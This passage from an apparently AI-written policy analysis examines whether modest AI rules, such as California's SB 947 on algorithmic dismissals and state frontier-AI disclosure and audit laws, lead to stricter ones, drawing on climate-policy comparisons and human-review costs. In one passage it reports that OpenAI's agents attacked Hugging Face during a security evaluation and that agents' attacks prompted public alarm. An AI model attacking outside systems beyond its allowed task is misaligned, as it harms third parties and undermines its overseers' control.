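| Burden of proof | No special rule | Once someone shows that software was used, the employer must show that it complied or did not rely primarily on it |
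| Exemption for federal work | Anything a federal contract or regulation requires | Only aircraft development, defence, space and national security |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

The signed law covers fewer people than SB 7 and gives them less information, but it is stricter about dismissals. An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person confirm the result before the dismissal (the third level) and must be able to prove that this happened. The employer must also disregard any output the reviewer finds misleading, whereas SB 7 required a review but did not specify what the employer had to do with such output.

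The human reviewer may "corroborate" the software's decision using the same data as the software. TechRadar incorrectly reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) that the human must bring separate evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947* (2026), describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose such a system recommends dismissing a driver for twelve dangerous manoeuvres, and the footage shows that other drivers were to blame. A manager who checked only that the log contained twelve alerts would confirm the mistake, and could still claim to have corroborated the decision.

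The law also doesn't define "primarily relies," and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase. An employer that shows a manager one performance review alongside the software's score may argue that it didn't rely primarily on the score, and so didn't have to corroborate it or notify the worker. Like the insurance laws, this law sets no minimum time for the review, and the employer can choose anyone as the reviewer.

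### What changed in a year

The bill's sponsors made large concessions to the governor. They left out the notices before use and eventually the limit on customer ratings, the two features he had criticised most. They sought stronger rules elsewhere. In June 2026 the bill still required an "independent investigation" before a dismissal, covered contractors and restricted software that predicts workers' behaviour. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill had undone concessions made in SB 7. Uber, Lyft, school administrators and local governments also opposed it. By September the bill no longer included the independent investigation, the coverage of contractors or the general limit on behaviour prediction.

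Leaving out contractors weakened California's law the most. Most people who drive for Uber and Lyft in California are contractors, and app workers are among the people most likely to lose their income because of an algorithm. The law now protects almost everyone except these workers, for whom the EU wrote its Platform Work Directive.

Support appears to have grown only slightly between SB 7 and SB 947. The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 to 14, with eight more votes in favour than SB 7 received, but the Senate vote was 28 to 10, almost the same as before, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. SB 947 is also the milder bill, so it was likely to gain a few votes anyway.

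Newsom's position had changed more than the legislature's. *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (California Employment Law Report, 2026) noted that this was his last chance to sign bills before his term ended. President Trump had reached a voluntary accord with technology companies the day before, and Newsom presented his package of 13 AI bills as a response to the lack of federal leadership. He cannot have been acting on evidence about the privacy agency's rules, because their duties on automated decisions had not yet begun. The concessions and the politics of the moment explain his signature better than the effects of any earlier rule.

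### Supporters found, and perhaps some created

Neither sequence shows a rule creating a constituency. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, represents 1,300 unions and 2.3 million members, who joined for reasons largely unrelated to software. There is no sign that the 2025 rules brought the federation members or money, or that SB 1120 did the same for the medical association. SB 7 never became law, so workers could not have become attached to rights under it.

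Their demands did grow, which could in principle be evidence of feedback. On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. AB 1979 extends the principle of SB 1120 from insurers to the places where doctors and nurses work. But it would count as ratcheting out only if SB 1120 had removed an obstacle to it, and no such obstacle is apparent. Health professionals had reason to want both laws from the beginning.

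Unions also won limits on workplace surveillance and a requirement to disclose when automation causes mass layoffs (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). They broadened their campaign after losing SB 7, before any Californian rule on AI dismissals had helped any worker. The bill was useful to them mainly because it gave them a draft and the governor's objections to it.

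The better case that early rules had an effect comes from their failures. Doctors were already required to review insurance denials when Cigna's records became public, and the story became a scandal because those reviews were an empty formality. The medical association cited news reports about insurers' use of such tools when it promoted SB 1120, in *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024). Article 22's public failure helped Europe's platform workers in a similar way. In both cases, however, the failure helped because there were already groups ready to use it, doctors in the first case and unions in the second.

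SB 947 could still create support after it takes effect. Dismissed employees will learn from the notice that software was the main basis for the decision and whom to contact, so some will realize that they have a grievance and a right. Unions also gain bargaining power because they can waive the law in a contract, but only if the contract itself protects workers from algorithmic management. An employer that dislikes the law might accept stronger terms in exchange for a waiver, which would give workers elsewhere a reason to join a union. But the waiver could also weaken the coalition, because unions whose contracts give members better protection have less to gain from improving the law for everyone else.

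## US state laws on frontier AI: from disclosure to audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of companies that build frontier AI models, meaning the largest and most capable models. California's governor had vetoed a similar requirement less than two years earlier. California and New York passed milder laws in between, so the order of events looks like policy sequencing.

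These laws oversee developers but do not themselves limit which decisions anyone may delegate to AI, and none of the four levels of oversight describes them. A bank could use a fully audited model to refuse a car loan, and these laws would give the applicant no new right to a human review. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) advises businesses to follow frontier AI laws separately from laws on automated decisions, such as Colorado's.

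### From a veto to yearly audits

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, clearer liability for harm | AI safety groups and the actors' union for; several of the largest developers against |
| California SB 53, in force January 2026 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | AI safety groups and Anthropic for; OpenAI and trade groups critical or opposed |
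| New York RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with faster incident reports and one audit | AI safety groups, Anthropic and OpenAI for |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with yearly audits | AI safety groups, Anthropic and OpenAI for; the trade group TechNet against the audits |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | AI auditors | Registration, rules on independence, an optional state credential | SB 813: AI safety groups for; trade groups against |

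Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because, he said, a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models but requires much less of their developers. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that replaced regulatory control with transparency. An early version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that legislators removed this requirement in response to opponents' concerns.

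Anthropic supported SB 53, saying it would formalise what leading developers already did. OpenAI warned legislators against creating another CEQA, the 1970 environmental law that many Californians blame for the state's housing shortage. According to Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, AI companies opposed even this modest bill because they saw it as the first step on a slippery slope towards stricter laws.

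New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53 in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to weaken it to bring it close to California's law and dropped the prohibition. The final version is still slightly stricter than SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that they need a single audit when they become large enough for the law to apply.

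Illinois made the audits annual. Auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, and developers must publish a redacted summary, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Penalties can reach $3 million per violation. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0. Illinois legislators modelled it on the laws in California and New York, which makes it also a case of modular scaling (deliberate copying).

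### Did SB 53 make audits possible?

SB 1047 and SB 53 meet two of Pahle and colleagues' three conditions. There was certainly a barrier, since the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 but Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. A stricter law than SB 53 has also followed in Illinois. The third condition is that SB 53 helped, which is uncertain.

OpenAI's change of position is the best evidence that California's disclosure law, SB 53, made it easier for Illinois to require audits. The company resisted SB 53 in 2025, then supported New York's law that December and the Illinois bill in 2026. A developer that already has to publish a safety framework in California can use much of the same work in Illinois, so the main new cost is the audit. California had also settled definitions and thresholds that Illinois could reuse.

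But SB 53 had been in force for only about five months when Illinois passed its bill, and companies' views of the risks were changing for other reasons. Anthropic had predicted in 2024 that some form of outside testing would be legally required. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release publicly. OpenAI may also have wanted the states to settle on similar rules that Congress could later adopt.

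Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, so it cannot have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents began that attack five days later, during a security evaluation.

In California the attack mattered much more. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7. On 30 August it approved the final text by 39 to 0, and the Assembly approved it by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Legislators amended the bill between the two Senate votes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. Newsom's reversal is clearer evidence. On 18 September he asked state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators, independent checks on safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes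 this as a response to public alarm over attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and says some of the ideas come from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

Wiener had not expected this so soon. In February 2026 he predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

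SB 53's limits did help the case for stricter rules. The law requires companies to report only the gravest incidents, such as those involving deaths or injuries, so advocates of regulation could cite the recent attacks as a reason to lower that threshold. It also gave the state safety frameworks that an outsider could check. SB 53 probably made the Illinois audits somewhat easier to pass, but in California the incidents mattered most.

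Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that SB 1047 came too early. A law against future risks brings costs before benefits, like the postponed duties in the EU and Colorado, and he thought the failed bill had left behind an organised opposition that would be more effective next time. Events in 2025 partly supported his view, since opponents got the audits removed from SB 53. He suggested building expert institutions first and waiting to push for binding rules until the risks were more tangible. Newsom's change of mind fits that advice about timing better than it fits a ratchet. Leicht also doubted that the early campaigns had much improved the chances of comprehensive legislation, but in this case they left a draft that Newsom could return to.

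### A market for audits

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest could impair their judgement, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. They can also apply for a credential as "independent verification organizations" if they are able to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. Newsom's September order gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for this credential, and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

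In Pahle and colleagues' terms, this work could lower an institutional barrier. TechNet complained that Illinois was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. Didech replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the audits. California is trying to make sure that firms can do them before it decides whether to require them.

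Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wanted the state to create this market. The 2025 version of the bill would have protected certified developers from lawsuits over injuries and property damage caused by their AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys both opposed that version. The laws that passed offer a weaker incentive. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm.

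Auditors would earn more if audits became more frequent or covered more companies, so they could come to support both changes. If six developers each paid $3 million a year, the market would be worth $18 million. Adding 200 smaller companies at $100,000 each would bring in another $20 million, more than doubling it. Auditors would have less reason to support a rule requiring a loan officer to decide every application. European certification bodies similarly defended their own role in the AI Act.

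Evaluators, who test what a model can do, would gain from rules that require such tests and give them access to unreleased models. But advocacy groups have done most of the lobbying for audits. Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, later supported the audit requirement in Illinois. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so part of the coalition existed before any of the laws passed.

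Insurers could benefit too, because an audit would help them estimate the risk of covering an AI company. So far they have mostly tried to limit their exposure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. Such exclusions could make developers more interested in audits, but requesting them is not the same as lobbying for stricter law.

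Developers may be the most powerful new supporters. A company that already pays for safety testing has a reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. Levin and colleagues described the same motive among companies that report their carbon emissions. This motive would help explain why Anthropic has asked for binding rules, though the company also says they are needed because the danger is growing.

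### Who writes the audit rules

Developers who help write the rules may choose audits they can easily pass. In Illinois, late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of trade secrets. Legislators also postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and stated that private citizens could not sue under the act. A June 2026 draft of SB 813 gave two of the seven seats on a standards commission to businesses that develop or use AI.

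Auditors also face a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from one of only six possible clients will hesitate to publish a damaging report. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, says his colleagues are considering how to prevent such conflicts (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

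Supporters of the laws can reply that developers' cooperation made them possible. SB 1047 failed when several of the largest developers opposed it, while SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers' influence also does not always weaken a rule. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed that California pay evaluators from a common fund run by the state, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. It also proposed letting the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model if an independent review confirmed a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI proposed annual compliance audits, but technical evaluations only when serious risks arise. The Russian technology site iXBT compares the two proposals in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

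The more basic weakness is that each developer writes the safety framework it has to follow. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework, but the company can weaken the framework itself. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge belonged to a voluntary policy, separate from the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53. But the same competitive pressure applies to any rules a developer writes for itself, so free riding is a barrier here too.

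In November 2026, California's agencies addressed this weakness by recommending that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

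One recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Depending on how the state used that power, companies might have to leave some decisions about AI research to people instead of delegating them to AI. The proposal concerns work inside AI companies, so it would not add any protection for the bank's loan applicants.

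### Washington and the states

The federal government has spent more than a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from those with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to establish that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

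Federal pressure can work against a state bill even without a federal statute. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

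Technology companies also spent millions of dollars on lobbying in California in 2025 and threatened to leave the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, launched that year with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The industry is therefore divided, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois law does not fully show where its leaders stand on AI regulation.

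A federal law could either stop the sequence or extend it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have required audits of large developers every six months. In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the software industry group BSA among the draft's supporters. But BSA opposed SB 813, which does not require any developer to be audited, so it may object more to separate state rules than to audits. The labour federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups criticised the limits on states, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against them.

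Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's version would let states keep tightening their rules beyond the federal standard, which the original bill would have prevented in these areas.

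The White House has promoted a voluntary alternative. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The government cannot enforce it. Newsom compared leaving regulation to the companies with letting "the fox" guard the henhouse. The accord could still enlarge the market for audits, and companies that honour it might come to want their competitors held to the same duty. But it also gives opponents of state laws an alternative to propose.

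By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the state rules. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, did not expect one.

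## What the cases share and where they differ

Four climate policies and four sets of AI rules provide evidence on whether a modest first rule leads to a stricter one. The table shows the number of years between adopting the first rule and adopting a stricter one.

| First rule | Who gained | Did the group exist before? | Years to a stricter rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: fixed price for renewable power, 2000 | Equipment makers, installers, investors | Mostly not | Under 10 for higher targets; 21 for a carbon price on heating and transport fuels | Targets rose, but the link from subsidies to the carbon price is doubtful |
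| California: renewable electricity quota, 2002 | Wind and solar companies | Partly | 9 | The state raised the target three times |
| Paris Agreement: national pledges, 2015 | The public, thinly | Not as an organised group | 6 | Pledges improved in 2021, then weakened overall |
| United States: clean energy tax credits, 2022 | Developers, factories, households | Partly | None | Congress ended many credits after three years |
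| Europe: French limit on automated profiling, 1978 | People subject to automated decisions, later app drivers | Unions did; a drivers' data-rights group did not | 46, or 8 from Article 22 of the GDPR (adopted in 2016) | The EU reserved dismissals of platform workers to humans |
| EU and Colorado: AI acts, 2024 | Job and loan applicants, once the duties start | Not as an organised group | None | The EU postponed its duties; Colorado replaced its act |
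| California: rules on insurance denials and AI at work, 2024–25 | Doctors and union members | Yes | 1 | A person must confirm dismissals that rely mainly on software |
| US states: disclosure by frontier AI developers, 2025 | AI safety groups, and perhaps auditors | Safety groups did | Under 1 | Illinois requires yearly audits |

The second step came soonest in the two cases where supporters had organised before the first rule. California's unions won a stricter law on dismissals in about a year, and Illinois required audits nine months after California required disclosure. Where the first rule had to help build support, the next step took most of a decade or longer. A quick second step is therefore poor evidence of sequencing, because the unions and doctors needed little help from the earlier rule.

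Rules also did better once somebody had benefited from them. Germany's tariff paid farmers and manufacturers from its first year, whereas the EU and Colorado put off duties that had not yet helped anyone. Governments raised their demands most convincingly when meeting them became cheaper, as happened with wind and solar power, but no AI rule has yet had that advantage. Article 22 and the older rules on insurance reviews helped by failing in public when organised groups were ready to use the failure.

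The American tax credits are the clearest exception, since they paid a large constituency that then lost. Texas is another, and it shows that a policy can mobilize its opponents as well as its beneficiaries. *A Direct Line to Legislators and Regulators*, a book chapter on Texas energy politics, describes how fossil fuel companies and industrial power users came to oppose the state's renewable energy policies and blocked reforms in the legislature and at the regulators. These opponents had better access than the beneficiaries did, and one of their lobbyists reportedly worked from a desk in a key senator's office.

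Eight cases are too few to show how often sequencing works, and they overlap. Three are from California, where one party has controlled both houses of the legislature throughout.

### Who earns more from a stricter limit

Groups that gain from AI oversight can want different things, depending on whether a stricter limit on delegation would raise or lower their income. Suppose a bank pays an audit firm $200,000 a year to check its loan software. If the state required people to make the loan decisions, the bank would need more loan officers, but the audit firm would lose that income because there would be no loan software to check.

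| Group | Effect on income if a person must approve each decision | Effect if a person must make each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers and others paid to decide | Up | Up further |
| Auditors and certifiers of AI systems | Up, if the law also requires checks on the system | Down |
| Companies that sell decision software | Down, if review makes the software less attractive | Down further |
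| Banks, insurers and employers that use it | Down | Down further |
| Applicants and patients | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |

Colorado's gas producers are the closest climate parallel to the auditors. They backed a programme that threatened coal but would have had good reason to fight one that threatened gas. Similarly, auditors could support a law that makes the bank check its AI system and then oppose a law that stops the bank from using the system.

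This matters more as the business of checking AI grows. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) cites earlier research in which market forces, as well as regulation, gave companies a strong incentive to improve AI assurance, the checking of AI systems against agreed standards. In a Lawfare podcast, the head of PACT AI, a new assurance body, and the chief scientist of the testing company UL Solutions discuss why AI evaluations must be repeated. They are probably right, since the systems and their uses keep changing, though a company that sells evaluations also has a commercial interest in repeating them.

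R Street, an American free-market think tank, warns of "Bootlegger and Baptist" coalitions. The phrase comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. R Street thinks AI safety rules are especially open to such coalitions, and that the resulting rules tend to favour established companies. Organic food shows one way this can go wrong, since producers have been able to choose favourable auditors or labels (Schiff 2026, *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*). Schiff also cites complaints that some AI auditors really work as consultants to the companies they check.

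Some people do not fit into the table. Doctors who treat patients do not decide insurance claims, but they gain when insurers find it harder to refuse a claim. An employee who approves an AI system's proposals would gain from a rule requiring people to make the decisions, if the employer kept that employee to make them. The test also misses people who act on principle, including many of the donors who defended California's climate law in 2010.

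A group's income from a rule also changes over time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that companies will automate the junior work that teaches people to recognise mistakes, so fewer people will later be able to check for them. They also expect experts to sell their knowledge as training data for the systems that replace them. An underwriter who earns extra money correcting an AI model's answers gains from delegation this year but may lose their job to it later. If they are right, the professions with the best reason to defend human decisions will shrink.

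Income gives a group a motive, but the group also needs political weight. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) lists four sources of that weight: the number of votes a group can deliver, public sympathy, money, and where its voters live. Doctors score well on all four. Auditors have some money but few votes. Job applicants can vote, but they are unlikely to do so over a rejected application.

### Solar power became cheaper, but human review may not

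Legal Planet uses the term "green spiral", which it credits to the political scientist Nina Kelsey, for a process in which growth in clean energy builds political support for policies that make it grow further. Falling costs help sustain the spiral because they make each new target less expensive for everyone outside the industry. The cost of human review of AI decisions might not fall in the same way.

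In an invented industry, AI systems make one million decisions a year and a person reviews every one. A review takes five minutes at $60 an hour, so each one costs $5 and a year of reviews costs $5 million. The AI processing costs $1 a decision at first and later falls to $0.10. After that, the number of decisions grows tenfold. The staff figures assume that a reviewer works 1,700 hours a year.

| | At first | AI becomes cheaper | Volume grows tenfold |
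|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| AI processing | $1 million | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| Human review | $5 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Review as a share of the total | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Full-time reviewers | 49 | 49 | 490 |

The review itself hasn't changed, but it has gone from most of the cost to nearly all of it, so an executive looking for savings would find little else to cut. Catalini and colleagues build their model on the same difference. The cost of automating a task falls with the cost of computing, while human time limits how cheap checking can get, so it becomes increasingly profitable for a company to use AI output that nobody has verified. Their model is theoretical, and they leave open how quickly any particular industry would reach that point.

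Tenfold growth raises the stakes equally on both sides. The reviewers now have a $50 million payroll to defend, and employers would save that much a year if the rule disappeared. If ten companies shared the saving equally, each would gain $5 million. Each of the 490 reviewers would lose their entire income, about $102,000. People fight hard for their incomes, and the reviewers could form a union. But ten companies can coordinate more easily than 490 people, and they already employ lobbyists. They could also send the work abroad, to reviewers who couldn't vote in the state that wrote the rule.

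The amounts alone do not predict who wins. Much depends on whether reviewers belong to an organised profession before the volume grows, and on whether the public thinks the reviews are worth having. If reviewing a decision costs $5 and reviewers correct one mistake in every hundred decisions, each correction would have to be worth at least $500 to cover the cost. Reviewers who miss most mistakes would struggle to justify that cost.

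Employers could weaken oversight without the attention a repeal would draw. If they kept 49 reviewers for ten million decisions, each review would last 30 seconds. The law would stand and the payroll would stay at $5 million, but the oversight would be close to nominal. Evidence from patent offices suggests that the quality of reviews would fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on examiners who got fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

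Better tools would cut the cost, and some of the savings look large. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. It compares choosing cases for review by risk alone with a combined approach that also sends reviewers errors flagged by AI. Where both approaches met the target, review by risk alone cost a median of 8 times as much as the combined approach if checking a flag took 2.5 minutes. The ratio fell to 4.2 if checking took 10 minutes, so the saving depends heavily on how long reviewers spend on each flag.

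A more reliable AI system could also need fewer reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. At ten million decisions a year and $5 a review, the lower rate would save $4.8 million a year.

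In the invented industry, tools that cut each review from five minutes to one would reduce the cost of reviewing ten million decisions from $50 million to $10 million. Employers would have much less reason to seek repeal, but the number of reviewers would also fall from 490 to 98, leaving fewer people to defend the rule. The trade-off was milder for solar subsidies because people bought many more panels as prices fell, which kept installers in work even while German manufacturers declined.

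Faster review may also be worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI system that wrote software. They were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong. Catalini and colleagues warn that a second AI system used as the checker may share the first one's blind spots.

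### How fast rules and AI systems change

German renewable energy companies took about fifteen years to start campaigning for high carbon prices. California took nine years to write its second renewable electricity target into law. Even the Paris Agreement, which schedules its rounds of pledges in advance, allows five years between them.

AI capabilities change within months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, task length would double four times, a sixteenfold increase, during the EU's 16-month postponement of its oversight duties.

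That does not imply sixteen times as many loan decisions. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related technical work, and a bank would not let a system decide loans if it failed half the time. METR also considers its estimates unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. But use can also jump suddenly. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting, and a patent office cannot train examiners quickly enough to match such an increase.

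AI legislation has moved faster than climate legislation in several cases. Schiff notes that governments changed the EU's AI Act and founded several safety institutes soon after generative AI became popular. But sequencing depends on slower changes, because companies have to invest, workers have to use their new rights, and both have to organise. The investments are also less durable than those in clean energy. A wind farm lasts for decades, and its owner has an interest in energy policy throughout, while software for supervising one AI model may be useless two models later.

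Waiting for better knowledge is also risky. Callander describes a race between regulators, who learn what a technology does by watching people use it, and an industry that gains political power as use grows. By the time the regulators know what to do, they may be too weak to do it. He points to cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. His argument therefore favours an early rule, even an imperfect one.

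But an early rule can also be the wrong one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that a first intervention can lock AI systems into a path that later regulation struggles to correct, and recommends policies that governments can revise or withdraw. This advice makes sense for the technology but is politically risky, because a rule's opponents can also take advantage of easy revision, as they did with Colorado's act.

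### Rules that could keep pace

Four kinds of provision might help an early oversight rule to tighten, or at least to survive.

**Increases written in advance.** A legislature could require human review on request from 2028, human approval of large loan refusals from 2030 and human approval of all refusals from 2032. The later stages would need no new vote, and banks could plan their hiring. But as with any scheduled ratchet, the strictest stage would need support from the start, and a later legislature could postpone it, as the EU did with its oversight duties. Lawmakers would also have to guess which decisions AI systems will be making in 2032.

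**Triggers tied to use or errors.** After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to score banks on their importance to the world economy, according to a 2026 Chatham House study of crises and AI governance. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. An AI law could likewise move a lender from review on request to approval of every refusal if its systems make more than 100,000 decisions a year or get too many wrong.

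Whether this worked would depend on the measure. If the trigger were the number of successful appeals, a lender could stay below it by making appeals difficult. A regulator could instead re-examine a random sample of decisions. If the sample had 400 decisions and the true error rate were 5%, the measured rate would usually fall between about 3% and 7%, which is accurate enough to distinguish that lender from one with an error rate of 15%. The trigger could also lighten the duties of a lender with very few errors. That would give the lender a reason to accept the law and to care about accuracy, though its loan officers would have less reason to support the law.

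**Levies that fund reviewers.** An article in the magazine Resources (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI use, named for the small units of text that models process. Some of the revenue would go into a permanent fund like those Norway and Alaska built from oil. A smaller levy could pay for oversight. Charging $0.50 for each of ten million decisions would raise $5 million, enough for reviewers to spend five minutes on one decision in ten. The budget would grow with the number of decisions, and the reviewers would not depend on the company they were checking.

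The income test reveals a problem with paying reviewers from a levy on AI decisions. They would earn more when AI makes more decisions, so they could become as attached to delegation as any auditor. Californian transit agencies became attached to carbon auction revenue in the same way.

Naito would use a price for a different purpose, to slow the growth of the work itself. In his model, oversight holds only while

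V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L the time needed to review each one, and C the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs would fill up in 2.6 years at 30% growth, but in about 5 years at 15%. Naito proposes to charge for features that a clerk can count, such as pages and citations, and to cap the load that reviewers accept.

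The model suits patent offices and courts, where anyone can easily submit more documents. It suits hospitals less well, because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses. Naito also presents the design as a way to delay overload. Under his assumed figures, it delays overload by a median of three years more than extra reviewers and better tools would. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappears if the effect wears off within about six years.

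A law could guard against nominal oversight by setting a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. With a five-minute minimum, a reviewer could handle at most 96 cases in an eight-hour shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds conditions that matter at least as much. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, have the information to judge its output, and suffer no harm to their careers when they slow things down. Their training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

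Regulators could also use planted errors as a test. If a company's reviewers caught only 20 of 100, the company would struggle to claim that their approval meant anything. A minimum review time alone would be easier to evade, since an employee can leave a file open for five minutes and read something else.

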